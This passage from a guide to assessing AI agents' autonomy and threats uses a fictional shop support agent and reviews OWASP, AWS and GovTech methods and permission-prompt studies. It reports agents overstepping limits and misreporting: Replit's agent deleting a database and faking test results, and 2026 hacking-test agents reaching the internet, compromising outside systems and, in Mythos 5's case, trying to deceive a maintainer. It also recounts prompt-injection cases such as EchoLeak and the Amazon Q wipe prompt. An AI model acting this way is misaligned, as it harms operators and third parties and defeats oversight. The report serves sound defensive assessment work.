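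The scores for human involvement also need careful interpretation, even though the raters agreed on them more often. Cihon and colleagues describe the applications Dream Team and GraphRAG as each having one sub-agent that consults a person and others that do the work without consulting anyone. Yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score for this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. Perhaps the person is the main source of input in one and a fallback in the other, but the score alone doesn't show that. Even when a person is "always" consulted, an agent with an automatic reply may continue after a delay if nobody answers.

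In version 2 of the support agent, the assessor would look for the code that holds each email and refund for approval, check that nothing can reach the payment account by another path, and find out what happens when no employee responds. If requests go through after an hour without an answer, version 2 works like version 3 every night, when no employees are there to respond.

### Logs

An agent's logs show how much autonomy it has in practice. The most detailed public study of such logs is Anthropic's, from February 2026. The researchers examined whole sessions from Claude Code, a single product used mostly for programming. They also examined tool calls from thousands of customers of the company's public API, through which other companies run their own agents on Anthropic's models, but they could see each of these calls only in isolation.

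The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the growth in the longest turns applies to a small minority of work. Experienced users approved everything automatically more often, but they also interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

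This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stepped in because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and had already received enough help in 7%. A rising interruption rate shows that people are present, but not that they would catch a dangerous action.

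Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses reduce the agent's autonomy in practice, but they are not a reliable barrier to prompt injection because they depend on the model's own behaviour, which an injection can change.

On the public API, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages, like Anthropic's overall figure for human involvement, are upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

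Claude scored 998,481 API calls from 1 to 10 on risk and autonomy. Most clusters of similar actions had low risk, while autonomy varied much more. A few clusters scored high on both.

| Cluster of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
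| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters, such as the stolen keys, are security tests. It cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. About 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which version 3 of the support agent does routinely.

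The study has other limits. It covers one company's models, and nearly half the API calls were for software engineering. Agents that make many calls are overrepresented. Because the researchers saw each API call in isolation, they could not detect harmful chains of calls. They also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later, so some agents may be less autonomous than they appear. The system dropped clusters with too few customers to protect privacy, so an unusual and dangerous deployment might not show up. A shop that examines its own agent's logs avoids most of these problems, since it can follow whole sessions and see who approved each refund.

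A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes the decisions. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, with about 8 when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude also made most of the planning decisions. Approval settings alone would not show this difference, because two people who both approve everything automatically may leave very different amounts of planning to the agent.

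### Approvals that nobody reads

Requiring approval lowers an agent's autonomy only if the person approving might refuse. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configured level indicates, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out.

Approvals fail in practice for two main reasons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts, because a session could otherwise involve hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

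The best measurements of how people respond to permission prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. To test for it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

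The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. But the decline over a session fits earlier findings that people pay less attention to a computer warning as it recurs, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises. That study also notes that researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code carefully look as closely at its actions. Similarly, an employee who carefully edits the support agent's replies may still approve its refunds with little scrutiny.

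The shop can test this in version 2. Suppose it slips 40 false refund requests into the queue over a month and blocks the payments. If the employee rejects 36, the approvals are a real check. If the employee rejects only four, 90% of the false requests have been approved, and the assessor should rate refunds as if they needed no approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends such tests, along with records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. An employee who approves a refund within two seconds probably hasn't reviewed it properly.

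It also matters whether people approve plans or individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw but only 3% of individual permission requests. Reavis ranks plan approval as a higher level of autonomy than action approval, yet people may give plans more thought. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

A higher autonomy level doesn't always mean more danger. Auto mode increases autonomy because a classifier checks each action in place of the user. Yet the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the same experiment, far more than people did. An assessor should therefore record automatic checks separately from the autonomy level, along with evidence of how well they work.

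### Mixed levels and changed settings

Many products have no single level. Staufer and colleagues rated Claude Code at L1 to L4, depending on its mode, and ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. Reavis leaves open whether a system should have one level or several. For a threat assessment, several are better, because each threat depends on particular actions. On Reavis's scale, the support agent would have these levels:

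| Action | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and orders | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Send mail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Refund up to €200 | No tool | 1 | 3 |
| Write to long-term memory | No tool | No tool | 4 |

Even version 1 reads customers' data without asking anyone, which its overall level of 0 doesn't show. Version 3 has a €200 limit on refunds but no comparable limit on its mail or memory. The level 4 ratings also depend on someone at the shop monitoring both. If an assessor has to give one number, the highest level among the actions that could do serious harm is safer than an average, because an average would let harmless actions offset dangerous ones.

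Users also change settings, so a level based on the defaults may be out of date. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed every command for a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Composio, one of the applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected, also consistently overrode AutoGen's default of running code inside a container.

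Suppliers also change defaults. Anthropic's switch to auto mode began on August 14, 2026, and applied unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. An assessment from July based on manual approval could be wrong by September, even if the customer had changed nothing. The assessor should read the settings from the running system, record the date and check them again after updates. If an administrator at the shop turns off approval for refunds under €50 during the Christmas rush, those refunds move from Level 1 to Level 3, but the design documents still describe version 2.

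## Working out which security threats apply

After recording the agent's tool access and autonomy, an assessor works out which threats apply. The most direct published method is the decision path in version 1.1 of OWASP's threat guide. It has six yes-or-no questions about the agent, and each "yes" adds threats from a list of seventeen, numbered T1 to T17.

### OWASP's six questions

| Question | Threats that a "yes" adds |
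|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? | T6 goal manipulation; T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviour; T8 untraceable actions |
| 2. Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions? | T1 memory poisoning; T5 cascading hallucinations |
| 3. Does it execute actions using tools, system commands or external integrations? | T2 tool misuse; T3 privilege compromise; T4 resource overload; T11 unexpected code execution; T16 protocol abuse; T17 supply chain compromise |
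| 4. Does it rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 identity spoofing |
| 5. Does it need people to achieve its goals or work effectively? | T10 overwhelming the human in the loop; T15 human manipulation |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 poisoned communication; T13 rogue agents; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |

If an agent plans its own steps, an attacker can try to change its goal (goal manipulation), either in one message or through small sub-goals added over time. The agent's actions are untraceable if its logs record too little to reconstruct what it did or why, which makes every other attack harder to investigate. Misaligned behaviour (T7) can arise without an attacker, so it is mainly a safety threat.

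Agents with memory are vulnerable to memory poisoning and cascading hallucinations. In OWASP's example of memory poisoning, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory records charter flights as free. In a cascading hallucination, the agent stores a false statement and later builds on it, so the error grows.

**Tools.** In tool misuse, an attacker gets the agent to use a permitted tool for the attacker's purpose, such as reserving 500 seats when the customer wanted one. In privilege compromise, the attacker gains extra rights, for example by persuading the agent to take temporary administrator rights for "troubleshooting" and then keeping them. An attacker can also flood the agent with work (T4), get it to run malicious code (T11), or tamper with a component before the developer installs it (T17). T16, which OWASP calls "Insecure Inter-Agent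 Protocol Abuse", also covers MCP, so it can affect an agent that works alone.

**Authentication.** Identity spoofing includes posing as a customer or colleague and stealing the agent's own long-lived credential. A thief with the credential can call the connected systems directly, bypassing the conversation and any safeguards built into it.

Some threats work through the people who review or use an agent's work. In T10, the attacker overwhelms the reviewers. OWASP gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims. The attacker makes it send reviewers thousands of minor approval requests, and the tired reviewers let large fraudulent claims through. Human manipulation exploits people's trust in the agent. An attacker might get an assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user then makes the transfer.

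A system with several agents faces threats that exploit the agents' trust in each other. For example, an attacker might pass a request back and forth between two agents until each assumes that the other has checked it.

The seventeen threats overlap a good deal. OWASP finds eleven threats to an example office assistant connected to a user's mail, files and calendar. For eight of them, the example attack starts with prompt injection. A single malicious email could therefore trigger most of the eleven, and an assessor who treats them as separate dangers will count the same weakness several times.

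### The support agent's answers

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own steps | Yes: T6, T7, T8 | Yes: T6, T7, T8 | Yes: T6, T7, T8 |
| 2. Stored memory | No | No | Yes: T1, T5 |
| 3. Tools | Yes: T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Yes: T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 | Yes: T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 |
| 4. Authentication | Yes: T9 | Yes: T9 | Yes: T9 |
| 5. People | Yes: T10, T15 | Yes: T10, T15 | No |
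| 6. Several agents | No | No | No |
| Number of threats | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Each of the three versions faces twelve threats. Versions 1 and 2 face the same twelve, although only version 2 can pay out money. Version 3 gains the two memory threats and loses the two human-related ones.

More autonomy can therefore remove threats as well as add them. Version 3 has no approver, so nobody can wear one down. But the approver could also refuse a false refund, so version 3 is more dangerous even though it faces one fewer threat.

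The two human threats don't disappear entirely, either. Version 3 writes directly to customers, who have good reason to trust mail from the shop. If an attacker plants a false payment address in the agent's memory, the agent may pass it on to them. That is human manipulation (T15), but answering "no" to question 5 rules it out along with T10. Approver overload can also return in another form if staff monitor version 3 through alerts. In OWASP's example of a home-security agent, attackers flood the human reviewers with false alarms. It is safer to answer question 5 for everyone who reads or reviews the agent's output, including customers.

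Some of the other questions are ambiguous too. Version 1 calls tools, so the literal answer to question 3 is yes. But its tools only read mail and orders and save drafts, so an assessor who takes "execute actions" to mean changing something outside the shop might answer no. That would cut version 1's list from twelve threats to six, and some of the six removed are real. The mailbox account can send mail as well as save drafts, strangers can flood the agent with messages, and the mail company could supply a compromised tool. "Yes" is the better answer, even though it also adds code execution, which is impossible for this agent.

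The answer to question 2 depends on what counts as memory. OWASP includes short-term memory, even the earlier steps of the current run. Under that definition, the answer would be yes for almost every agent, and versions 1 and 2 would have fourteen threats each, two more than version 3. The table uses a narrower definition because anything an attacker plants in versions 1 and 2 is gone when the session ends.

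As worded, question 4 would wrongly rule out identity spoofing for an agent that takes every sender's word for who they are. Such an agent doesn't rely on authentication, but it is the easiest to fool. The support agent's tools log in to other systems, so its answer is yes, but the shop still needs to ask how the agent knows that a message comes from the customer whose order it discusses.

### Checking each threat's preconditions

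The decision path gives a starting list of threats, which the assessor then has to check against the inventory. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives typical preconditions that are more specific than OWASP's questions. Attacks through memory need a memory that the attacker can write to, attacks through tools need a tool with weak input checks, and attacks through cloud services need credentials with excessive permissions. The survey also records where an attacker's influence persists, such as in the current session, the memory or a supplier's update channel.

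For the support agent, this check gives a more useful table. It leaves out T7 and the three threats that need several agents.

| Threat | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 memory poisoning, T5 cascading hallucinations | No lasting memory | No lasting memory | A false note affects later sessions |
| T2 tool misuse, T6 goal manipulation | Misleading drafts | False refunds and mail, if an employee approves them | False refunds and mail |
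| T3 privilege compromise | Mailbox account can also send | Mailbox account and payment key | Mailbox account and payment key |
| T4 resource overload | Flood of incoming mail | Flood of incoming mail | Flood of incoming mail |
| T8 untraceable actions | A person knows what went out | Approvals leave a record | Only the logs explain a refund |
| T9 identity spoofing | Stranger poses as a customer | Stranger poses as a customer | Stranger poses as a customer |
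| T10 overwhelmed reviewers | Too many drafts | Too many approvals | Only if staff review alerts |
| T11 code execution | Cannot run code | Cannot run code | Cannot run code |
| T15 human manipulation | Employee trusts a draft | Employee trusts a request | Customers trust a message |
| T16 protocol abuse | Only with MCP or similar | Only with MCP or similar | Only with MCP or similar |
| T17 supply chain | Mail tool | Mail and payment tools | Mail and payment tools |

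Version 3 is worse than version 2 in the rows on memory, tool misuse and untraceable actions, but the rows on resource overload and supply chain barely change. If the shop wants to know how removing the approvals would increase its risk, it can discuss the rows that got worse.

### AWS's four scopes

AWS takes a broader approach with its scoping matrix, which places a whole agent in one of four scopes, each with its own security challenges. The running example is an agent that arranges meetings.

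| Scope | What the calendar agent does | Main security challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times, and a person books the meeting | Protecting the fixed workflow, including from prompt injection; keeping separate runs apart |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves | Securing approvals; preventing the agent from bypassing them; keeping oversight effective |
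| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time without asking, after a person starts it | Keeping control while it runs; keeping it to its task; monitoring and explaining its actions |
| 4. Full agency | Sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time unprompted | Checking its behaviour continuously; enforcing limits; preventing it from drifting into new capabilities; keeping it in line with the organisation's goals |

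As in OWASP's decision path, some problems mainly affect the middle of the scale. For example, bypassed approvals are a main challenge only in scope 2. According to AWS, people don't have less work in the higher scopes, because they approve fewer actions but do more auditing and validation.

In its public-sector guidance, AWS says many organisations most need clarity on the boundary between scopes 2 and 3. In scope 2, a person approves each action before the agent carries it out. In scope 3, the agent acts alone within set limits and should escalate cases that exceed its authority, explaining what it tried and why it is unsure.

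AWS accepts that tool access and autonomy can vary separately, but in its matrix they rise together, from "none" to "limited", "high" and "full". Elsewhere, AWS describes the scopes as a guide to how strict the controls should be for a system's "autonomy level", as though there were only one scale.

Version 2 of the support agent fits scope 2 well, but versions 1 and 3 are harder to place. Version 1 looks like scope 1, but it chooses its own steps, and scope 1 agents follow fixed ones. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a shorter overview, also describes read-only service accounts as sufficient in the lower scopes, but version 1's mailbox account can save drafts and send mail. Version 3 is the hardest to place because it starts work when a message arrives, without an employee's involvement, which suggests scope 4. But scope 4 also means comprehensive access to many systems, and version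 3 has only a mailbox, an order database and a refund tool with a limit.

### A matrix with two dimensions

The Cloud Security Alliance published a reply by Ken Huang, who co-chairs its AI safety working group. Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects to the name "no agency", since a read-only agent still decides which sources to search and how to combine them, and can leak private data in the process. Huang also separates the two properties that AWS joined. The rows of the new matrix record whether the agent can read, write or both, and the columns record its autonomy. (Huang labels the columns "agency level", although AWS uses "agency" for the other dimension.)

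| | A. Low autonomy | B. Medium autonomy | C. High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Read-only** | A person reviews its queries | It searches alone within limits on volume | A fraud monitor searches transactions all day and alerts staff |
| **2. Write-only** | A person approves every change | A configuration agent needs approval only for live systems | It changes systems alone, and software reverses changes that cause errors |
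| **3. Read and write** | A person approves each complete task | A security agent handles known attacks and asks about new ones | A security agent finds and contains attacks alone |

The main risk with a read-only agent is that it leaks data, and with a write-only agent that it damages data. An agent that can both read and write can find a target and then exploit it. Meta's Rule of Two restricts similar combinations.

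The fraud monitor is the best argument for this design because it reads millions of transactions without supervision but cannot block any of them, and AWS's single scale has no suitable place for such an agent. However, Huang ranks its risk inconsistently. The text describes the monitor (1C) as lower risk than an agent that can make changes only with approval (2A). Huang also scores each agent by multiplying its row number by a rank for autonomy, which gives the monitor 3 and the other agent 2, and so recommends stricter controls for the monitor. Either agent could reasonably be ranked as riskier, depending on how sensitive the transactions are and how carefully people check the changes.

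The rows divide actions into reads and writes, so saving a draft counts the same as paying a refund, and versions 1 and 2 of the support agent both fall in cell 3A. Version 3 belongs in 3C, or perhaps 3B because of its €200 limit. Its long-term memory doesn't affect which cell it falls in.

Huang's advice on introducing agents is more useful here. An organisation should increase either autonomy or data access, but never both at once. The shop would benefit from extending this rule to memory, because version 3 changes approvals and memory in one step. If fraud rises afterwards, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

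### Which properties make a risk worse

OWASP has a second method for identifying an agent's threats from its properties, in version 0.8 of AIVSS, its scoring system for agent vulnerabilities. AIVSS lists ten core risks and, for each, the "amplification factors" that increase it most.

| Core risk | Factors that increase it most |
|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Autonomy, tools, natural language |
| Access control violation | Tools, changing identity, memory |
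| Cascading failures | Autonomy, several agents, unpredictability, opacity |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Autonomy, changing identity, several agents, context |
| Identity impersonation | Changing identity, opacity, natural language |
| Memory and context manipulation | Memory, context, opacity |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | Autonomy, tools, context, self-modification |
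| Supply chain and dependency risk | All ten, especially autonomy, tools and self-modification |
| Untraceability | Opacity, changing identity, unpredictability |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Natural language, autonomy, unpredictability, context |

"Natural language" means ordinary text directs the agent's tools, and "context" means the agent uses information about its surroundings to make decisions. An agent has a changing identity if it can take on different roles or permissions while it runs. Opacity means people cannot trace the agent's decisions.

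Between versions 2 and 3, the support agent's autonomy and memory increase. The table names autonomy in six rows and memory in two others, so eight of the ten risks get worse. But the table doesn't establish that a risk exists. For example, autonomy increases multi-agent exploitation, but the support agent works with no other agents. The table also has no factor that decreases as autonomy increases, and none of its ten risks is specifically about overloaded approvers, so an assessor who used it alone would not find that version 3 loses that threat.

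The table is more useful after the decision path has produced a list of threats, because it shows which property the shop could change. For example, the shop could reduce memory manipulation in version 3 by keeping the agent's notes for less time or by recording where each note came from. OWASP's scoring formula also uses the factors.

The order of the ten risks is an unreliable guide to priorities. OWASP says the order reflects experts' view of their severity, with tool misuse first and cascading failures third. But in a December 2025 OWASP survey, its contributors ranked access control violation highest, tool misuse in the second tier and cascading failures near the bottom. The average rankings were also close together, with the highest and lowest separated by only 31% of the possible range.

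### Starting from capabilities

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. It shares the initials ARC with TrustX's framework but is a different method. It starts with an agent's capabilities, such as running code or making business transactions, rather than its individual tools. Several search tools may do the same job, while a single GitHub server lets an agent both read and change code. Rules for each tool would be too detailed and soon out of date, whereas capabilities change slowly and make sense to people without technical training.

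The framework has thirteen capabilities in three groups. Cognitive capabilities include planning and delegating work. Interaction capabilities include official communication, business transactions and internet access. Operational capabilities cover code, files and data, and system management. The assessor considers three ways each capability could fail: the agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. The assessor then notes the harm each failure would cause. For versions 2 and 3 of the support agent, the method gives risks like these:

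| Failure | Refunds | Mail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a mistake | Refunds the wrong order | Promises something the shop doesn't offer |
| An outsider manipulates it | Pays a refund because of hidden instructions | Sends one customer's details to another |
| A tool malfunctions | Pays twice after a confirmation gets lost | Sends the same reply twice |

Two of the three rows describe problems that can occur without an attacker, whereas most of OWASP's seventeen threats require one. The double refund in particular is easy to miss when following the decision path, because nobody has misused a tool or compromised a supplier.

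The definitions cause a problem for version 2, though. Khoo and colleagues define a capability as something the agent can do autonomously, and official communication as publishing messages "without human oversight". Under a strict reading, version 2 lacks the official communication capability because an employee approves every email. An assessor would then skip the risks that the approvals are supposed to contain, which would be a mistake if the employee approves everything unread. It is better to list capabilities as if there were no approvals, and then consider the approvals.

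Khoo and colleagues criticise the OWASP threat guide and similar methods for being highly complex, especially for developers without security training, and for relying heavily on human oversight. But their own framework is large. It applies the same three failures to the agent's components (model, tools, instructions and memory) and to three aspects of its design, which makes twenty elements and sixty combinations before the assessor considers any harm. They accept that some combinations make no sense, and suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This shortens the list but leaves out threats that nobody has written about yet.

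### The OWASP Top 10 and other catalogues

OWASP released a shorter list alongside version 1.1 of the threat guide in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduces the list's entries, ASI01 to ASI10. The middle column of this table matches those entries to T1–T17 by comparing their descriptions, and the last column uses OWASP's own mapping to its core risks.

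| Top 10 entry | Closest threats | Main core risk |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | T6 | Goal and instruction manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | T2 | Tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | T3, T9 | Access control violation |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | T17 | Supply chain and dependency risk |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | T11 | Tool misuse |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | T1 | Memory and context manipulation |
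| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | T12, T16 | Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | T5 | Cascading failures |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | T15 | Identity impersonation |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | T7, T13 | Access control violation |

The Top 10 is convenient for training or a quick review, but it has no questions to determine which entries apply to a particular agent. It also has no separate entry for resource overload, untraceable actions or overwhelmed reviewers. ASI09 comes close to covering overwhelmed reviewers, since it includes persuasive explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions.

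MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, starts from the attacker's techniques. One entry, which Dehghantanha cites, is a prompt that gets the model to reproduce the prompt itself. This can reinsert an attacker's instructions in later sessions, which is one way to poison version 3's memory. An assessor can use ATLAS to make a threat concrete enough to test.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: models, data, agent frameworks, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of tools and services. These layers help show who has to fix a problem. OWASP places memory manipulation mainly in the data layer, and untraceability in the model and monitoring layers. OWASP considers MAESTRO comprehensive but doesn't follow it in its threat guide, partly because such methods can put off newcomers.

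### Four incidents

Real incidents can test these categories, because an assessor should be able to find the right one before the harm occurs. In EchoLeak, hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data without its user noticing, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify it as goal hijack. This kind of attack doesn't require an agent with powerful tools. Version 1 could leak data if an employee clicked a link in one of its drafts. If an assessor had answered "no" to the tools question because version 1 mostly reads, question 1 would still put goal manipulation on the list, but tool misuse would be left out.

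An attacker added a prompt to the public code repository of Amazon Q, a coding agent, instructing the agent to "wipe the system to a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the change in version 1.84.0, which affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, though the prompt didn't work as the attacker intended. OWASP's threat guide classifies this as a supply chain attack (T17), whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues give it as an example of tool misuse. Both are right, since the attacker got in through the supply chain and meant to do the damage with the agent's tools. Reviewing changes to the repository, a supply chain defence, might have stopped the prompt from reaching users. Limiting what the agent could delete, a defence against tool misuse, would have protected users if the prompt still reached them.

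Replit's coding agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP's threat guide also classifies this incident as a supply chain threat, although nobody attacked Replit or tampered with a component. OWASP blames poor separation between test and live systems, tools that ran without a sandbox, and unvalidated prompts. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the same incident as a rogue agent. In GovTech's terms, it is more simply a failure of the agent while managing files and data. The supply chain label could mislead an assessor, because keeping the agent away from the live database would have prevented the loss, while signing software and checking suppliers would not.

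In a 2026 test, a Meta model mistakenly received internet access and exploited a vulnerability. This case also fits the attack categories poorly, because no outsider manipulated the model. OWASP's question about tools would not have revealed the mistake, since the answer is "yes" for an agent with any tools, whether or not it has internet access. GovTech's framework lists internet access as a separate capability, but an assessor working from the intended setup would have left it out. With either method, someone has to try to reach the internet from the agent's environment before the test begins.

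## Working out which safety threats apply

Nobody attacked Replit's coding agent or the Meta model, yet both acted against their operators' wishes. OWASP's list covers such cases mainly under T7, misaligned behaviour, so an assessor needs to check separately for harm that requires no attacker. In an accident, the agent does the wrong thing by mistake. In misuse, its own user directs it to do harm. In misaligned action, the agent pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user wanted, or pursues their goal by means they would have forbidden. In the extreme case, people lose control of the agent and can no longer correct or stop it.

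| Threat | Tools it needs | Autonomy it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Any tool whose effects are hard to undo | Little, if a reviewer can miss the error | A mistake by the model or a faulty tool |
| Misuse by the user | Tools that let the user do more harm, or do it faster | Little, though more autonomy adds scale | A user who intends harm and a model that complies |
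| Misaligned action | Tools that reach beyond the task | Long stretches without a check on each action | A tendency to press on regardless, and enough capability to find a way |
| Loss of control | Credentials, other machines or the controls meant to stop the agent | Nobody can step in soon enough | The same tendency, and enough capability to get around the controls |

Tool access and autonomy give an agent the opportunity to cause harm, but they don't establish that it will. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where the models could have sabotaged safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. This is limited evidence, because a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The researchers also measured how well the models could recognise it.

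### Accidents

Suppose version 3 of the support agent pays 200 refunds a day, averaging €60, and gets 1% of them wrong. The shop would lose €120 a day on two wrong refunds, which it might accept. In version 2, an employee who catches three quarters of the errors would reduce the loss to €30 a day.

The larger danger is an error that repeats. If the shop changes the layout of its order database and the agent misreads it, all 200 refunds could be wrong, costing €12,000 a day until someone notices. A team of employees would probably make scattered mistakes, and one of them would ask about the new layout.

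The risk of error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of at least one. If a more capable model errs a tenth as often per step, but users respond by giving it 500-step tasks, the chance is again 39%. Greater capability therefore reduces accidents only if people don't delegate so much more that they cancel the improvement.

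A simple agent can cause accidents too. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and many cases involved systems built for a single purpose. The inventory's column on undoing effects is therefore a better starting point for judging accident risk than the model's test scores. If the shop keeps hourly copies of its database, it loses up to an hour's orders when an agent deletes the database.

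### Misuse by the agent's own user

Approval offers little protection when the approver is misusing the agent. In version 2, an employee can ask the agent to refund a friend and then approve the refund. The shop could require a second employee's approval, or have the payment software check that each refund matches a returned order and goes to the original card. Lowering the agent's autonomy without one of these checks would only slow the employee down.

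Autonomy mostly affects the scale of misuse. An employee using version 1 to deceive customers has to send each message by hand, whereas an agent that sends messages itself could write to every customer overnight.

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The agent had access to ordinary security software, partly through MCP. It did 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. These human approvals protected nobody, because the people giving them wanted the attacks to succeed.

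The campaign was a security threat to its targets, but for someone assessing Claude Code it was misuse, since the agent was serving the users who instructed it. The attackers also needed Claude to comply, so they presented the work as legitimate security testing. Claude's limited capability hindered the campaign somewhat, because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results.

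### Misaligned action: the incidents of July 2026

Outside laboratories, most evidence of misaligned action comes from users' complaints. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* reports a study that found nearly 700 cases of agents acting against their users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, with a five-fold increase over the period. The cases came from experiences that users shared publicly (Milli Chronicle, 2026). They show that the problem occurs in ordinary use but not how often, because the number of people using agents also grew and people tend to post striking failures. Some may be accidents.

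Three organisations published much more detailed accounts in the summer of 2026. All concerned tests of hacking ability, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| Organisation | Access to the internet | Autonomy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 21 July | None intended, but agents obtained it through a shared software server | Agents ran without approval of each action | Agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
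| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | Open by mistake, while the prompt said there was none | Agents worked for about 10 to 34 hours without human turns | Agents entered outside organisations' systems; malicious software ran on 15 real machines |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), disclosed in early August | Open on purpose | No live check on each action | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, with no known real-world harm |

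An assessor who relied on the intended setup would have listed internet access only for AISI. That list would have been wrong from the start for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it could have been correct until the agents found a way to reach the internet, so the access an agent has can depend on its capability as well as its configuration.

AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive a real person who maintained it, but the maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of raising the alarm, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had not set up live monitoring of these agents, and general security monitoring happened to flag the traffic.

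DH Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026) lists the five contributing factors from AISI's technical report:

- The agents had open internet access.
- The developers' safety classifiers were off.
- No second AI checked actions before they ran.
- An error in the prompt made some tasks impossible within the rules.
- Nobody had told the agents what was off limits online.

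Of the five factors, only open internet access concerns what the agents could reach. The missing classifiers and live checks concern autonomy, because either safeguard might have stopped an action. The impossible tasks and missing limits concern the assignment. None of these factors is a property of the model, yet the other five models in the test took no unsanctioned actions. AISI also found that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI could not confirm that the faulty prompt had made matters worse.

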